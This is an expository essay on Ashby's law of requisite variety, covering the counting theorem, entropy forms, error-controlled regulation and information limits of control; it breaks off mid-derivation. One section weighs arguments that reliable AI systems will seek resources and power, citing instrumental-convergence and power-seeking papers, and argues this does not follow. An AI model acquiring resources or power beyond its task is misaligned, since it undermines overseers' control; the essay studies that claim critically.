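# Ashby's law of requisite variety and whether robust regulation demands growing capacity

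## What a regulator does and what "capacity" can mean

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping some quantity within limits despite outside disturbances. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In outline, a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses to the disturbances it meets. A press photographer with twenty subjects, each needing its own exposure and focus, needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby admitted that the law is obvious in simple cases like this one, but he expected it to be useful for systems too large to grasp by intuition alone, such as a country under a dictator.

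The theorem belongs to cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener, who named the field, defined as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. The proof doesn't depend on what the regulator is made of, so the theorem covers both thermostats and nervous systems. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences. One suggested consequence is that a system which must succeed under many different conditions has to keep adding capacity, and will therefore gather energy, money and control over its surroundings. Whether any of this follows depends a good deal on what "capacity" means and on which of several claims about capacity someone is making.

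Ashby (1903–1972) studied zoology at Cambridge and medicine in London, and spent most of his career in psychiatric hospitals before moving to the University of Illinois in 1960. The University of Illinois Archives describe 25 notebooks, kept over 44 years, in which he worked out the law and other ideas. In the preface to the 1956 book, he wrote that he wanted to clarify the principles to follow when trying to restore normal function to a sick organism as complicated as a human patient. Two years later, in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), he discussed extremely complex systems in general.

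### Disturbances, regulators and essential variables

Ashby begins with survival, using the example of a mouse chased by a cat. The mouse's posture, temperature and even number of ears can change during the chase, and people will still agree that it survived unless it ends up in four pieces. Survival therefore means staying within some subset of the mouse's possible states. In practice, the edge of that subset is marked by a few quantities that Ashby calls essential variables, such as body temperature. A disturbance is anything that would move an essential variable if nothing responded, and the regulator is whatever responds.

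His simplest example is a laboratory water bath with a thermostat. The essential variable is the water's temperature, and the acceptable range is, say, 36 to 37°C. The disturbances are whatever might drive the temperature out of that range, such as somebody pouring in cold water, a cold object being lowered into the bath, or a draught blowing across it.

Ashby then imagines choosing between two such baths. He tests both for a day against similar disturbances and looks at the temperature records. He can work out when heat or cold arrived from Model A's record but not from Model B's, so he prefers Model B. A good regulator keeps information about the disturbances from reaching the essential variable. The same test applies to an automatic pilot, whose passengers should be unable to tell whether it is gusty outside, and to a family's breadwinner, who, if skilled enough, may get the household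 through hard times without anyone at home noticing.

A steady outcome is therefore poor evidence that the regulator's surroundings were calm. It also gives little indication of how much the regulator was doing or how much more it could have done, so anyone judging its capacity needs evidence besides its success.

A variable can be kept steady in very different ways. A tortoise's shell reduces a wide range of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside, without responding to any of them. Ashby's example at the other extreme is a fencer in a deadly duel who wears no armour and relies on parrying. The fencer has to watch his opponent closely, prepare for the attack and meet it with a movement that fits. If he succeeds, his blood volume stays normal, much as if there had been no duel.

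Ashby regarded the shell and the parry as fundamentally the same, since both stand between a disturbance and an essential variable, and at first he drew them as a single block. He later split the block into R, the regulator proper, which takes different values for different disturbances, and T, the "hard external world" together with any internal matters that the regulator has to take for granted. T may absorb some of the disturbance while R does nothing. The shell is part of T, and what it does is usually called buffering. The fencer's eyes, nerves and sword arm make up an R.

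### Variety

Responses and disturbances can be compared by their variety, which is the number of distinguishable elements in a set. A string of twelve letters made up only of a's, b's and c's has a variety of three. It is often more convenient to use the base-2 logarithm of this number, measured in bits, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of about 5.7 bits. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, while his wife can distinguish their sex but not their breed. He contributes 3 bits and she contributes 1, so together they have 4 bits, enough to distinguish sixteen classes.

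Variety depends on who or what is distinguishing the states. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 settings, but an observer too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36.

The same applies to a regulator's responses. Its repertoire is the set of different responses it can make, and its variety is the size of that set. If a heater dial has a hundred marks but they produce only five noticeably different effects on the water, its variety for regulating the water is five. The theorem relates the regulator's variety to the variety of the disturbances. Under its conditions, the variety of the outcomes can fall below a certain minimum only if the variety of the responses increases.

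### Seven senses of capacity

"Capacity" can mean at least seven different quantities, and a water bath can have more or less of each. People ordinarily call a regulator with a large repertoire capable, which makes it easy to think of it as powerful or rich too.

| Sense | What it measures | In the water bath |
|---|---|---|
| Repertoire | How many different responses the regulator can make | The number of heater settings that make a difference |
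| Information | How much about the disturbances reaches the response in a given time | How finely and how often the thermometer reading reaches the heater |
| Internal model | How well structure inside the regulator mirrors what it regulates | A stored rule for how fast the bath cools after a litre of cold water goes in |
| Control authority | How large, fast and far-reaching the physical responses can be | The heater's wattage and its warm-up time |
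| Energy | What the responses consume | The electricity the heater draws |
| Reserve | A stock that bad spells draw down | A battery for power cuts |
| Outside resources | Things beyond the regulator that it can use or command | The mains supply, and a technician who will shut the window |

Repertoire and control authority are probably the easiest pair to confuse. A heater with a hundred settings between zero and a hundred watts has fifty times the repertoire of one with only two settings, off and three kilowatts, but it is too weak to counteract a bucket of ice water. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what it takes for people to stay in control of AI, uses "variety" for both quantities. On its account, a heating system too weak to warm a room during a blizzard lacks the requisite variety, and one that responds too slowly lacks "temporal" variety. The paper also distinguishes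 intrinsic variety from effective variety. A boiler built to heat the room may be configured never to run at full power, and only the responses it can actually make count.

The weak heater failed because it lacked one particular setting, the three-kilowatt one, and a hundred more weak settings would not have helped. There is a case for calling this a lack of variety, since in Ashby's scheme a missing strong response counts like any other missing response, and adding the three-kilowatt setting does enlarge the repertoire by one. But using "variety" to cover force as well as number can make a theorem about counting responses look like a theorem about how powerful they are.

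Ashby deliberately left energy out of his account. Biologists used to ask how a fertilised egg could grow at all, he says, and they found the answer in fats, enzymes and free energy. In cybernetics, he takes the energy for granted and asks why the egg grows into a rabbit and not a dog or a fish. He suggests defining the subject as the study of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". Later in the book he describes a crane that runs on compressed air, in which a force of one pound moving a lever through an inch can raise a thousand pounds by the same distance. The operator's movement of the lever is the signal, and the compressed air supplies the energy for the lift. The amount of selection a task requires can therefore differ enormously from the amount of work, although compressing the air also takes work.

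The fencer shows the difference between repertoire and information. If he is blindfolded, he knows every parry but cannot match one to the thrust. A beginner with perfect eyesight can see the thrust but may have the wrong parry, because he knows only one. An internal model differs from both. An example is the fencer's knowledge that this opponent usually feints before he lunges. In 1970 Conant and Ashby claimed that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be successful and efficient as a regulator for survival, which is a much stronger requirement than having enough responses.

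Reserves can replace skill entirely. In Ashby's example, a resourceful breadwinner keeps the family from noticing hard times. A mediocre earner with ten years' savings could do the same, at least until the money ran out.

Ashby included some outside resources in his account from the start. His list of things that may protect an essential variable includes the rabbit's burrow, the hermit crab's shell, the pikeman's pike and the swordsman's sword, all parts of the environment that the organism uses. But an organism can use such a resource without controlling the supply, as when a rabbit does well with one burrow and no control over the rest of the field.

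Command over resources can also greatly exceed the ability to regulate. People commonly said that Hitler's control over Germany was total, but Ashby replied that, under his law, it amounted as regulation to "just 1 man-power". He offered this as an exact statement that the future would have to test, and it is surely too hasty if the regulator includes officials who watch and decide on the dictator's behalf. But a dictator considered alone may command nearly everything in a country and still be able to take in and respond to only as much as one person can.

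### Three claims about capacity

Even if "capacity" is used in only one of these senses, such as heating power, the sentence "a reliable regulator needs capacity" can express three different claims.

The adequacy claim is that a successful regulator has enough capacity for the disturbances it meets. It compares the heater's current capacity with the current cold, regardless of next year's weather.

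According to the growth claim, a regulator needs more capacity over time. Whether it does depends mostly on the disturbances. A water bath exposed to the same draughts and the same cold flasks every day needs no more heating power in its tenth year than in its first. But if a fencer's opponent studies him between bouts, last year's parries may stop working.

The acquisition claim is that the regulator will act to get more capacity. For this to happen, some part of the system must detect or anticipate a shortfall and act to correct it, and more capacity must be available. A water bath has no mechanism for doing this. If it is moved to an unheated shed in January, it needs more heating power, but the heater just runs at full power while the water goes cold. Acquisition can also happen without any growth in need, as when a householder whose expenses never change adds to his savings all his life.

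In biology, it is easy to mistake adequacy for acquisition, because the organisms available for study are those whose regulators were good enough. Ashby explains their defences by elimination. Over some two thousand million years (his figure for the age of the earth), forms with defective defences died out, leaving those with shells, claws and brains. Tortoises have shells because selection removed the gene patterns that built worse protection, not because any tortoise looked for one, whereas hermit crabs do look for their shells. Both animals satisfy the adequacy claim, so their survival alone does not show which of them acquired its armour.

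This difference matters to some arguments about AI, which hold that a system that reliably steers outcomes will, for that reason, gather resources. A related idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals favour the same means, such as survival and resources. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 version, quoted in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, which implies that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Several later versions claim only that such means are useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects some of these and points out how much they leave to be shown, including that a system will pursue what is useful and how far it will go. Most people pursue money some of the time, for example, but few rob banks for it, and hardly anyone seeks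 permanent control over humanity.

"Power", like "capacity", is used somewhat loosely in these discussions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) informally defines it as the ability to influence outcomes, so an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results. Power in this sense is closer to a repertoire of actions than to a stockpile of resources, and an agent could have a lot of it while owning very little.

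Keeping these claims separate has some practical importance. If reliable success were enough to produce acquisition, making an AI system more dependable would also make it more acquisitive. But if acquisition depends on further premises about what the system aims at, what it could reach and the drawbacks of taking it, those premises can be examined, and they may be false for some designs.

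## The counting theorem and its conditions

Ashby's proof bears on the adequacy claim and concerns capacity in the sense of repertoire. It uses a game between two players, D and R, with a table of letters. D moves first and picks a row. R sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator, and the table for T, the world as R finds it.

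### A game that R always wins

Ashby's first table has three rows and three columns.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get a by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. He can force b or c just as reliably, so Ashby says he has complete control of the outcome.

R needs all three columns for this. Without γ, he would lose whenever D played 3. He also needs to see D's move, because if he picked among all three columns at random, he would get an a only a third of the time.

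### The bound

Few tables are this favorable to R, and Ashby wanted a result that didn't depend on how the outcomes were arranged. If a column contains the same outcome twice, R can sometimes keep the same move when D changes his, which makes the game too easy. Ashby therefore began by requiring that no outcome appear more than once in any column. Then using the same response against two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes.

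The theorem applies to a table with r rows and c columns that meets the condition. If D plays every row at least once, the number of different outcomes is at least r divided by c, whatever strategy R uses. In other words, the variety of the outcomes is at least D's variety divided by R's.

Any outcome k appears at most once in each column, so at most c cells in the table contain it, and R can use it to settle at most c rows. To settle all r rows, R needs at least r/c different outcomes. Ashby's own proof goes down the table one row at a time. R marks a k in the first row and must switch to a new column in each later row to mark another k. After c rows, R has used every column and needs a second outcome.

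Perfect regulation means a single outcome, which requires at least as many columns as rows. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, derive this case from the pigeonhole principle. If every state of the environment needs its own response, there can't be fewer responses than states. Usually, though, more than one outcome is acceptable. If m are, each column contains at most m acceptable cells, so R needs at least r/m columns. For example, nine disturbances and three acceptable outcomes require at least three responses.

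Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three can't. But an experiment can fill in the table for a particular case, and the table may turn out not to meet the condition.

### Enough responses can still fail

Ashby illustrates the bound with a table of nine rows and three columns. The version below adds two final columns that show an optimal strategy.

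| D's move | α | β | γ | R's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | γ | k |
| 2 | k | e | f | α | k |
| 3 | m | k | a | β | k |
| 4 | b | b | b | any | b |
| 5 | c | q | c | α | c |
| 6 | h | h | m | α | h |
| 7 | j | d | d | α | j |
| 8 | a | p | j | γ | j |
| 9 | l | n | h | γ | h |

The bound is nine divided by three, so at least three outcomes must occur. Ashby calls this the least possible variety, assuming that everything falls as favourably as it can. In this table, R can't get below five. Row 4 gives b whatever R does, and b appears in no other row. Row 5 offers only c and q, which appear nowhere else. Row 1 offers f and k, row 7 offers d and j, and row 9 offers h, l and n, so these three rows have no letter in common. Rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 therefore need five different outcomes between them, and the strategy in the table produces exactly five.

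The size of the repertoire doesn't determine how well R can do, either. If he loses one column, the bound is five outcomes whichever two remain (nine divided by two, rounded up). But his best result is six outcomes with α and γ, seven with β and γ, and eight with α and β. Adding γ to α and β helps him a lot, while adding β to α and γ helps very little. The value of a further response depends on the table and on the responses R already has.

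This necessary condition is easily mistaken for a sufficient one. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* states that one system can regulate another "if, and only if" its variety is higher. But equal variety is enough in the three-by-three game, and even a table with a hundred columns does not help if none of them contains an acceptable outcome. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, reverses the inequality, which turns the minimum on the variety of outcomes into a maximum, and concludes that a regulator with more variety than the disturbances counters them perfectly.

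An outcome can have low variety and still be bad, and Ashby's proof deliberately ignores any target. If b is fatal, R dies in row 4 under every strategy, including the one that gives the fewest distinct outcomes. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015) similarly point out in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* that entropy can't distinguish one perfectly definite state from another. For example, a patient who is certain to die has an outcome with no variety. Girolami and colleagues suggest judging regulation by a cost function, which scores how far the result is from the desired one.

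### The same bound in bits

In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction. If V stands for variety in bits and O for the outcomes, the bound is

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

In the nine-row table, D has about 3.17 bits of variety and R has about 1.58, which leaves a minimum of 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. Each time R doubles his repertoire, he gains one bit and can lower the minimum by one bit.

Ashby then gives a more general version using Shannon's entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits and allows some states to be more likely than others. When all states are equally likely, entropy equals variety in bits. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about R's response once the disturbance D is known.

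The no-repeats condition now becomes a condition on uncertainty. If R's move is fixed, the outcome must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), where E is the essential variable. The rest is bookkeeping. There are two ways to split the joint uncertainty about D and R:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

By the condition, H(E|R) is at least as large as the last term. And knowing R can't, on average, make E more uncertain, so H(E) is at least as large as H(E|R). Putting H(E) in place of the last term therefore gives

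H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

Ashby finally relaxes the condition. He lets the outcome be less uncertain than the disturbance by up to K bits even when R does nothing but repeat one move. The bound falls by the same amount:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

Suppose, for example, that four equally likely draughts would cool a water bath by one, two, three or four degrees, and that its heater can add one, two, three or four degrees. H(D) is 2 bits. If the heater always adds two degrees, H(R) is zero and the water ends up at any of four temperatures, so H(E) is also 2 bits. If the heater matches every draught, H(R) is 2 bits and H(R|D) is zero, so the minimum for H(E) falls to zero. The heater reaches this minimum because the water always returns to the same temperature.

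The term H(R|D) is the penalty for responses that don't fit the disturbance. Suppose the heater picks its setting at random. It still uses its whole repertoire, but H(R|D) is now 2 bits and cancels H(R), so the bound is back at 2 bits. The actual result is about 2.7 bits, which is worse than leaving the heater alone. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (Heylighen, 2014) gives the example of someone who has several snakebite antidotes but doesn't know which snake bit him.

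A crude thermometer helps a good deal. If it distinguishes only the two weaker draughts from the two stronger ones, the heater can add one degree for the weak pair and three for the strong pair. The water is then either at the right temperature or one degree below it, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. This heater uses only two settings but does better than one whose setting is picked at random from four.

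K accounts for buffering. Suppose a lid on the bath reduces the cooling, so that the two weaker draughts each lower the temperature by one degree and the two stronger ones each lower it by two. K is then 1 bit, and two heater settings are enough for perfect regulation. In Heylighen's example, clothing thick enough to stop the fangs is also a buffer, and nobody has to identify the snake.

Heylighen credits this extended form of the law to Aulin-Ahmavaara's *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (1979), a paper on social classes and hierarchies that starts from an extension of Ashby's theory. In *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a page on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and C. Joslyn credit Aulin with adding the term H(R|D), which they say was only implicit in Ashby's non-probabilistic version. But Ashby's 1956 book also contains the probabilistic version, with both H(R|D) and K.

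The choice between counts and entropies matters for robustness. Suppose a draught strong enough to ruin the bath comes on one day in a thousand, and the air is still on all the others. Counting gives two conditions, or 1 bit. The entropy is only about 0.01 bits, so by that measure a heater that can't counter the draught looks almost perfect. Girolami and colleagues note that the entropy reading applies to long runs of independent trials, and they return to Ashby's plain counts for one-off or correlated cases. Counts are probably also the better choice for anyone who wants a system to succeed under every condition, including rare ones.

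### When one response handles several disturbances

Ashby's condition on columns often fails, as it does in another of his tables, shown here with a winning strategy added.

| D's move | α | β | γ | δ | R's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d | a | a | γ | a |
| 2 | a | d | a | d | γ | a |
| 3 | d | a | a | a | γ | a |
| 4 | d | b | a | b | γ | a |
| 5 | d | a | b | d | β | a |

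Here R can get an a against all five disturbances with two responses, playing γ against the first four rows and β against the fifth. If D never plays 5, R can always play γ without looking at D's move.

A weaker form of the theorem still holds. If no outcome appears more than k times in any of R's columns, R can get the same outcome in at most k rows per column, so the number of outcomes is at least r/(kc). In this table, k is 4. If R uses only γ, the bound is 5/4, so there must be at least two outcomes, and R gets exactly two, a and b. The K in the extended formula is the logarithm of k.

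Ashby gives a more everyday example in an exercise about a butler who is expecting one guest but doesn't know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can please whoever comes, since sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B. Two drinks are therefore enough for three possible guests, but he has to see who has arrived before choosing. Adding ten more brands of whisky would give him many more drinks to offer but wouldn't help, because none of the guests drinks whisky.

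The repertoire that a task requires is the smallest set of columns that together contain an acceptable outcome in every row. Its size equals the number of disturbances when each disturbance needs its own response, but otherwise it can be much smaller.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes the same point with a bacterium. The bacterium has only two actions, speeding up its random movements and slowing them down, yet these are normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons in quite a complicated environment. The page rejects the common claim that a controller's variety must always be at least as great as that of the disturbances, because the claim leaves out K.

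The slogan "only variety can destroy variety" needs the same correction. If R always plays γ in the five-row table, his own variety is zero bits, yet the five disturbances lead to only two outcomes because the table blocks the rest of the variety. Ashby wrote that such blocking is occasionally enough for survival by itself. The slogan is false unless it is read with his condition, to mean that only variety in R can remove whatever variety the rest of the world lets through.

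The same web page also advises always maximising a system's internal variety, since the possible disturbances are unlimited. This may be reasonable advice for unforeseen cases, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which sets a minimum for a given list of disturbances. The butler with ten more whiskies has increased his variety without improving his regulation.

### What counts as a different disturbance

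Some writers save the stronger claim by changing how they count disturbances. Ryan counts two disturbances as one if the same response can counter both, and he adds in a footnote that this way of counting "does a lot of the work" in the law. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam likewise define the environment to include only states that require different responses. On this definition the bacterium faces two disturbances, however many chemicals are in the water, and its two actions match them.

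Ryan's rule has a problem if the butler finds a bottle of brandy. Sherry suits Mr. A and Mr. C, and brandy suits Mrs. B and Mr. C. By the rule, Mr. C isn't distinct from either of the others, but Mr. A and Mrs. B have no drink in common. The sensible answer is that the butler faces two kinds of guest rather than one. But to get that answer, he has to work out the fewest bottles that will do, which is the number the law was meant to bound.

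Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the concept "a limited tautology" rather than a generally applicable law. Ashby would probably not have objected to the word "tautology", since he said himself that experiment could not threaten the law. Dewhurst's more serious complaint is a practical one, that treating the law as an empirical truth may lead designers of controllers to miss some of their options. The water bath example supports this, because an engineer who counts four draughts and concludes that the heater must have four settings may never consider the lid.

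The law has content if we count the disturbances without looking at the responses, and then check whether any response deals with more than one of them. The count can turn out to be a poor guide to how many responses are needed, and we learn something about the world when it does. If we count disturbances by the responses they require, the law is always true but can't be used to discover what is required.

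How one counts outcomes matters just as much. The heater needed four settings to return the water to exactly the right temperature. If a degree below is also acceptable, two settings are enough. If the owner then requires the exact temperature again, the heater needs twice as many settings, although the draughts have not changed.

Coarse records can also look like buffering. Suppose there are four equally common snakes, each with its own antidote, and the only recorded outcomes are "alive" and "dead". A victim who picks an antidote at random survives one time in four, so the uncertainty about the outcome is about 0.8 bits. The formula without K gives a minimum of 2 bits, but it doesn't apply here because the column for each antidote contains "dead" three times, which breaks the no-repeats condition. K has to be at least 1.2 bits to make up the difference, even though no physical barrier protects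 the victim. K measures any merging of different disturbances into the same outcome, whether it results from a physical barrier or from how the outcomes are recorded.

Variety also depends on the scale of the description. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) points out that a microscopic difference in the environment does not necessarily require a different state in a large control system. A description of the bath that listed the position of every air molecule would give D an enormous variety, but the heater would need to respond to almost none of it.

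A system can also have enough states in total while one of its parts has too few. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe two rooms, each with a thermostat that is either on or off. If the rooms get cold independently, there are four combinations of need, and the thermostats have to work independently to match them. A heater with four settings in the first room and none in the second would also provide four states and pass the simple count, but the second room would stay cold. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam therefore require each part of the system to match its own part of the environment. They also require the system to have at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale, where a larger scale means a coarser description.

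These requirements can conflict. A national education policy can't fit towns with different needs, but letting each city set its own policy on international trade would be equally ineffective. An army of ants may have more fine-grained variety than its surroundings and still be unable to move a large object unless the ants coordinate, which reduces the number of things they can do separately. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam show that when the parts and their individual behaviour are fixed, more complexity at one scale means less at another.

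A regulator with a large repertoire can still be simple. In one of Ashby's exercises, D and R each play a whole number, the outcome is R − 2D, and the target is 37. R can always win by following a single rule, which is to play 37 + 2D, even though this may require an unlimited number of different responses.

### What the table leaves out

Ashby's game doesn't account for time. After D moves, R can study the row for as long as he likes before responding. In a real bath, the thermometer may register the draught only after the water has cooled, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts measuring too infrequently as a shortage of variety in time. Ashby allows one cell to stand for a whole history, such as a thirsty animal finding relief or dying of thirst. This keeps the counting simple but leaves out how long the animal had to find relief.

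R's moves also use no resources in the game, so γ is as easy to play as α, and playing γ once never prevents R from playing it again. One can include resource use in the outcomes by giving "warm" and "warm, with the fuel gone" different letters. Someone then has to decide which of them is acceptable, because the proof doesn't determine that.

The proof does not assume that R has goals. D can be the weather and R can be a metal strip that bends when warm, although Ashby speaks of players and winning. The argument concerns which cells a rule selects, so it does not by itself support the acquisition claim.

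The columns are already there when the game begins. Heylighen's explorer in the Amazonian jungle has a gun for dangerous animals, medicines, water filters, and legs fit for running and climbing trees. All of these enter the formula in the same term, as varieties of action. The bound is the same whether he trained for a response, inherited it, bought it or took it from somebody else.

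## Regulation as a flow of information

In Ashby's game, the regulator R sees the disturbance D's move in full before responding. A real regulator has to find out what the disturbance is and then get a response to where it will have an effect, and it can fail at either stage. Ashby's examples include a driver who can't see through a wet windscreen and a ship whose rudder has stuck. He therefore also described the regulator as a communication channel, which takes in information about the disturbance and passes it on as a response. On this reading, the variety a regulator can remove is limited by its channel capacity, which is the most information it can pass on in a given time.

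The entropy formula already contains this result. As Girolami and colleagues point out, the difference H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between the disturbance and the response, written I(D;R). It measures how many bits the response carries about the disturbance. The bound then becomes

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K.

Any uncertainty in the disturbance must therefore pass through the regulator, disappear through buffering or other merging (K), or show up in the outcome.

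In one of his exercises, Ashby describes a ship whose bridge can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second. The telegraph carries about 0.6 bits a second and the wheel about 5.6. If these controls are normally enough, the gusts, traffic and shoals the ship must respond to can't amount to much more than 6 bits a second.

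In another exercise, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His signallers can bring him a total of 576,000 bits a day, and he can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. Even with perfect intelligence, his orders could match less than 4 per cent of the enemy's variety. A larger army wouldn't change this figure as long as every order came from him. He may not, however, need a separate answer to every manoeuvre.

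Changing targets also take up capacity. Suppose someone sends a regulator new targets at 20 bits a second, while disturbances would add 2 bits a second to the outcome if the regulator did nothing. For complete control, the regulator must take in at least 20 bits a second about the targets and 2 about the disturbances, and its output must carry at least 22.

### Shannon's correction channel

Ashby recalls in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* that he found the law before he saw its connection with a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon's theorem 10 concerns a noisy line with a second channel for corrections. An observer compares the sent and received messages and uses the second channel to tell the receiver how to correct the errors. The receiver can remove nearly all the errors only if the correction channel has enough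 capacity for the uncertainty the noise creates.

For example, suppose a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. There are only about ten errors a second, but the observer needs about 81 bits a second to indicate where they are.

Ashby compares the disturbance to noise and the regulator to a correction channel. The "message" is unusual because it never changes. A water bath, for example, has to stay at the same temperature, so its message has zero entropy.

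Ashby used this comparison to explain why animals have sensitive skins and explore out of curiosity, although both expose them to more variety than they immediately need. Because information that reaches the regulator can help it block disturbances that threaten survival, he concluded that an organism should take in as much of this information as it can. The formula supports this conclusion only until I(D;R) and K together equal H(D). At that point, the bound no longer prevents a perfectly steady outcome, and more information about the same disturbances can't lower the bound further.

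### Regulators that react only to errors

A mouse that sees a cat can reach its hole before the cat strikes. A thermostat in a water bath can respond to a disturbance only after the temperature has changed, because its information about the disturbance comes through the temperature it is meant to keep steady. Ashby calls this kind of regulator error-controlled and argues that it can't be perfect.

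The proof uses the same game, except that R's move now depends only on the outcome. No outcome appears twice in any column. If two disturbances led to the same outcome, R would answer both with the same move, and that outcome would appear twice in the move's column, which the condition rules out. Every disturbance must therefore produce a different outcome, so R achieves no regulation.

Less formally, an error-controlled regulator that kept the outcome perfectly constant would cut off its own supply of information.

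Thermostats nevertheless work quite well, because temperature changes gradually and small errors do little harm. A drop of a tenth of a degree can trigger the heater in time to prevent a drop of five degrees. The body responds similarly at high altitude, where a prolonged lack of oxygen leads it to make more red blood cells. This correction begins only after the shortage occurs, but it keeps the shortage from getting worse.

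The proof also assumes that the response depends only on the current outcome. A heater that also stores its previous setting can eventually cancel a steady draught completely, although the draught's first effects still get through. Faster information helps too, and Ashby's examples are the fatty sheaths that speed up nerve signals, the sense of smell, and the cables that let a port prepare for a ship with a perishable cargo.

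### What a bit of measurement can achieve

Control engineers distinguish open-loop control, in which the action doesn't depend on the system's current state, from closed-loop or feedback control, in which it does. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much better feedback can be. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts and C the controller's action. Their answer is

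ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C),

where ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy. Each bit that the controller learns about the system can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best open-loop control could remove.

Their simplest example is a binary digit that the controller can either leave alone or flip, like a lamp in another room with a button that switches it between on and off. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, pressing the button blindly leaves the full bit of uncertainty. Someone who knows the lamp's state can ensure it ends up off. With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, each reading supplies about 0.53 bits of information, leaving about 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

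A separate "off" button would make the sensor unnecessary, since pressing it gives the same result from either state. The open-loop term in the bound accounts for this effect and plays much the same role as Ashby's K.

Touchette and Lloyd gave a fuller proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). Once the controller has taken a reading, it in effect acts as an open-loop controller on a narrower range of possible states. The average uncertainty over those states is H(X|C), and the chosen action can reduce it by at most ΔH(open). The total reduction is therefore at most ΔH(open) plus the mutual information, H(X) − H(X|C).

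This argument works only if ΔH(open) is the largest reduction over every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups. One lever tips the first two cups into a tray, and another tips the last two. Pulling either lever blindly reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. One bit of information, identifying the pair of cups that holds the marble, is enough to choose the right lever every time and remove all 2 bits. The one-bit measurement therefore increases the reduction by 1.5 bits. This is consistent with the argument because a lever can remove a full bit when the marble is known to be in its pair of cups.

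A controller can also waste information. Suppose a sensor's errors are typically as large as the deviations it measures, and both follow a bell curve. Each reading then supplies half a bit. If the controller subtracts the full reading, it replaces the original deviation with an equally large sensor error and gains nothing. Subtracting half the reading instead makes full use of the half bit.

The bound covers a single step of control. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak, because a controller can use earlier measurements when choosing a later action, and summing the information at each step leaves this out. The paper adds that some strategies may violate the summed bound.

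Touchette and Lloyd also considered chaotic systems, in which small differences grow at each step. If every available action lets the uncertainty grow by at least half a bit per step, for example, the controller needs at least half a bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. In a simulation of one such system, Touchette and Lloyd switched the controller on at step 50, and it held the state near its target until they switched it off at step 150. The chaotic motion then returned immediately, because the earlier control had not made the system itself any less unstable.

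### The data-rate theorem

Engineers have worked out the minimum flow of information most precisely for linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed multiple of the present one plus the control and the disturbance. If the state doubles at each step without control, so does any uncertainty about it. The controller therefore needs one bit per step to offset the doubling, and slightly more to cope with new disturbances.

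A system with several variables can stretch in some directions and shrink in others. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it does so, and the unstable ones are those with a size above 1. The data-rate theorem requires

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|,

where R is the rate in bits a step and the sum runs over the unstable eigenvalues λᵢ. A system with eigenvalues 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits a step. The third eigenvalue adds nothing, because errors in that direction shrink without help.

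*Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with extending this result from one variable to several, for disturbances of limited size. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), Nair and Evans proved a version for noisy systems in which the average squared error must stay bounded. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) notes that for linear systems with known parameters, the critical rate depends only on the product of the unstable eigenvalues.

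### A worked case

Consider the system

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + d(t),

where x is the state, u is the control and d is a disturbance that can take any value between −½ and ½. A sensor sees x exactly but can send the controller only R bits a step. Let L be the width of the interval in which x might lie before the message arrives.

The message can distinguish 2^R parts of the interval, so it reduces the width to L/2^R. Unequal parts wouldn't help in the worst case, since at least one of them would be wider than this. The system then doubles the width. The control shifts the interval without changing its width, and the new disturbance adds 1. The next width is therefore

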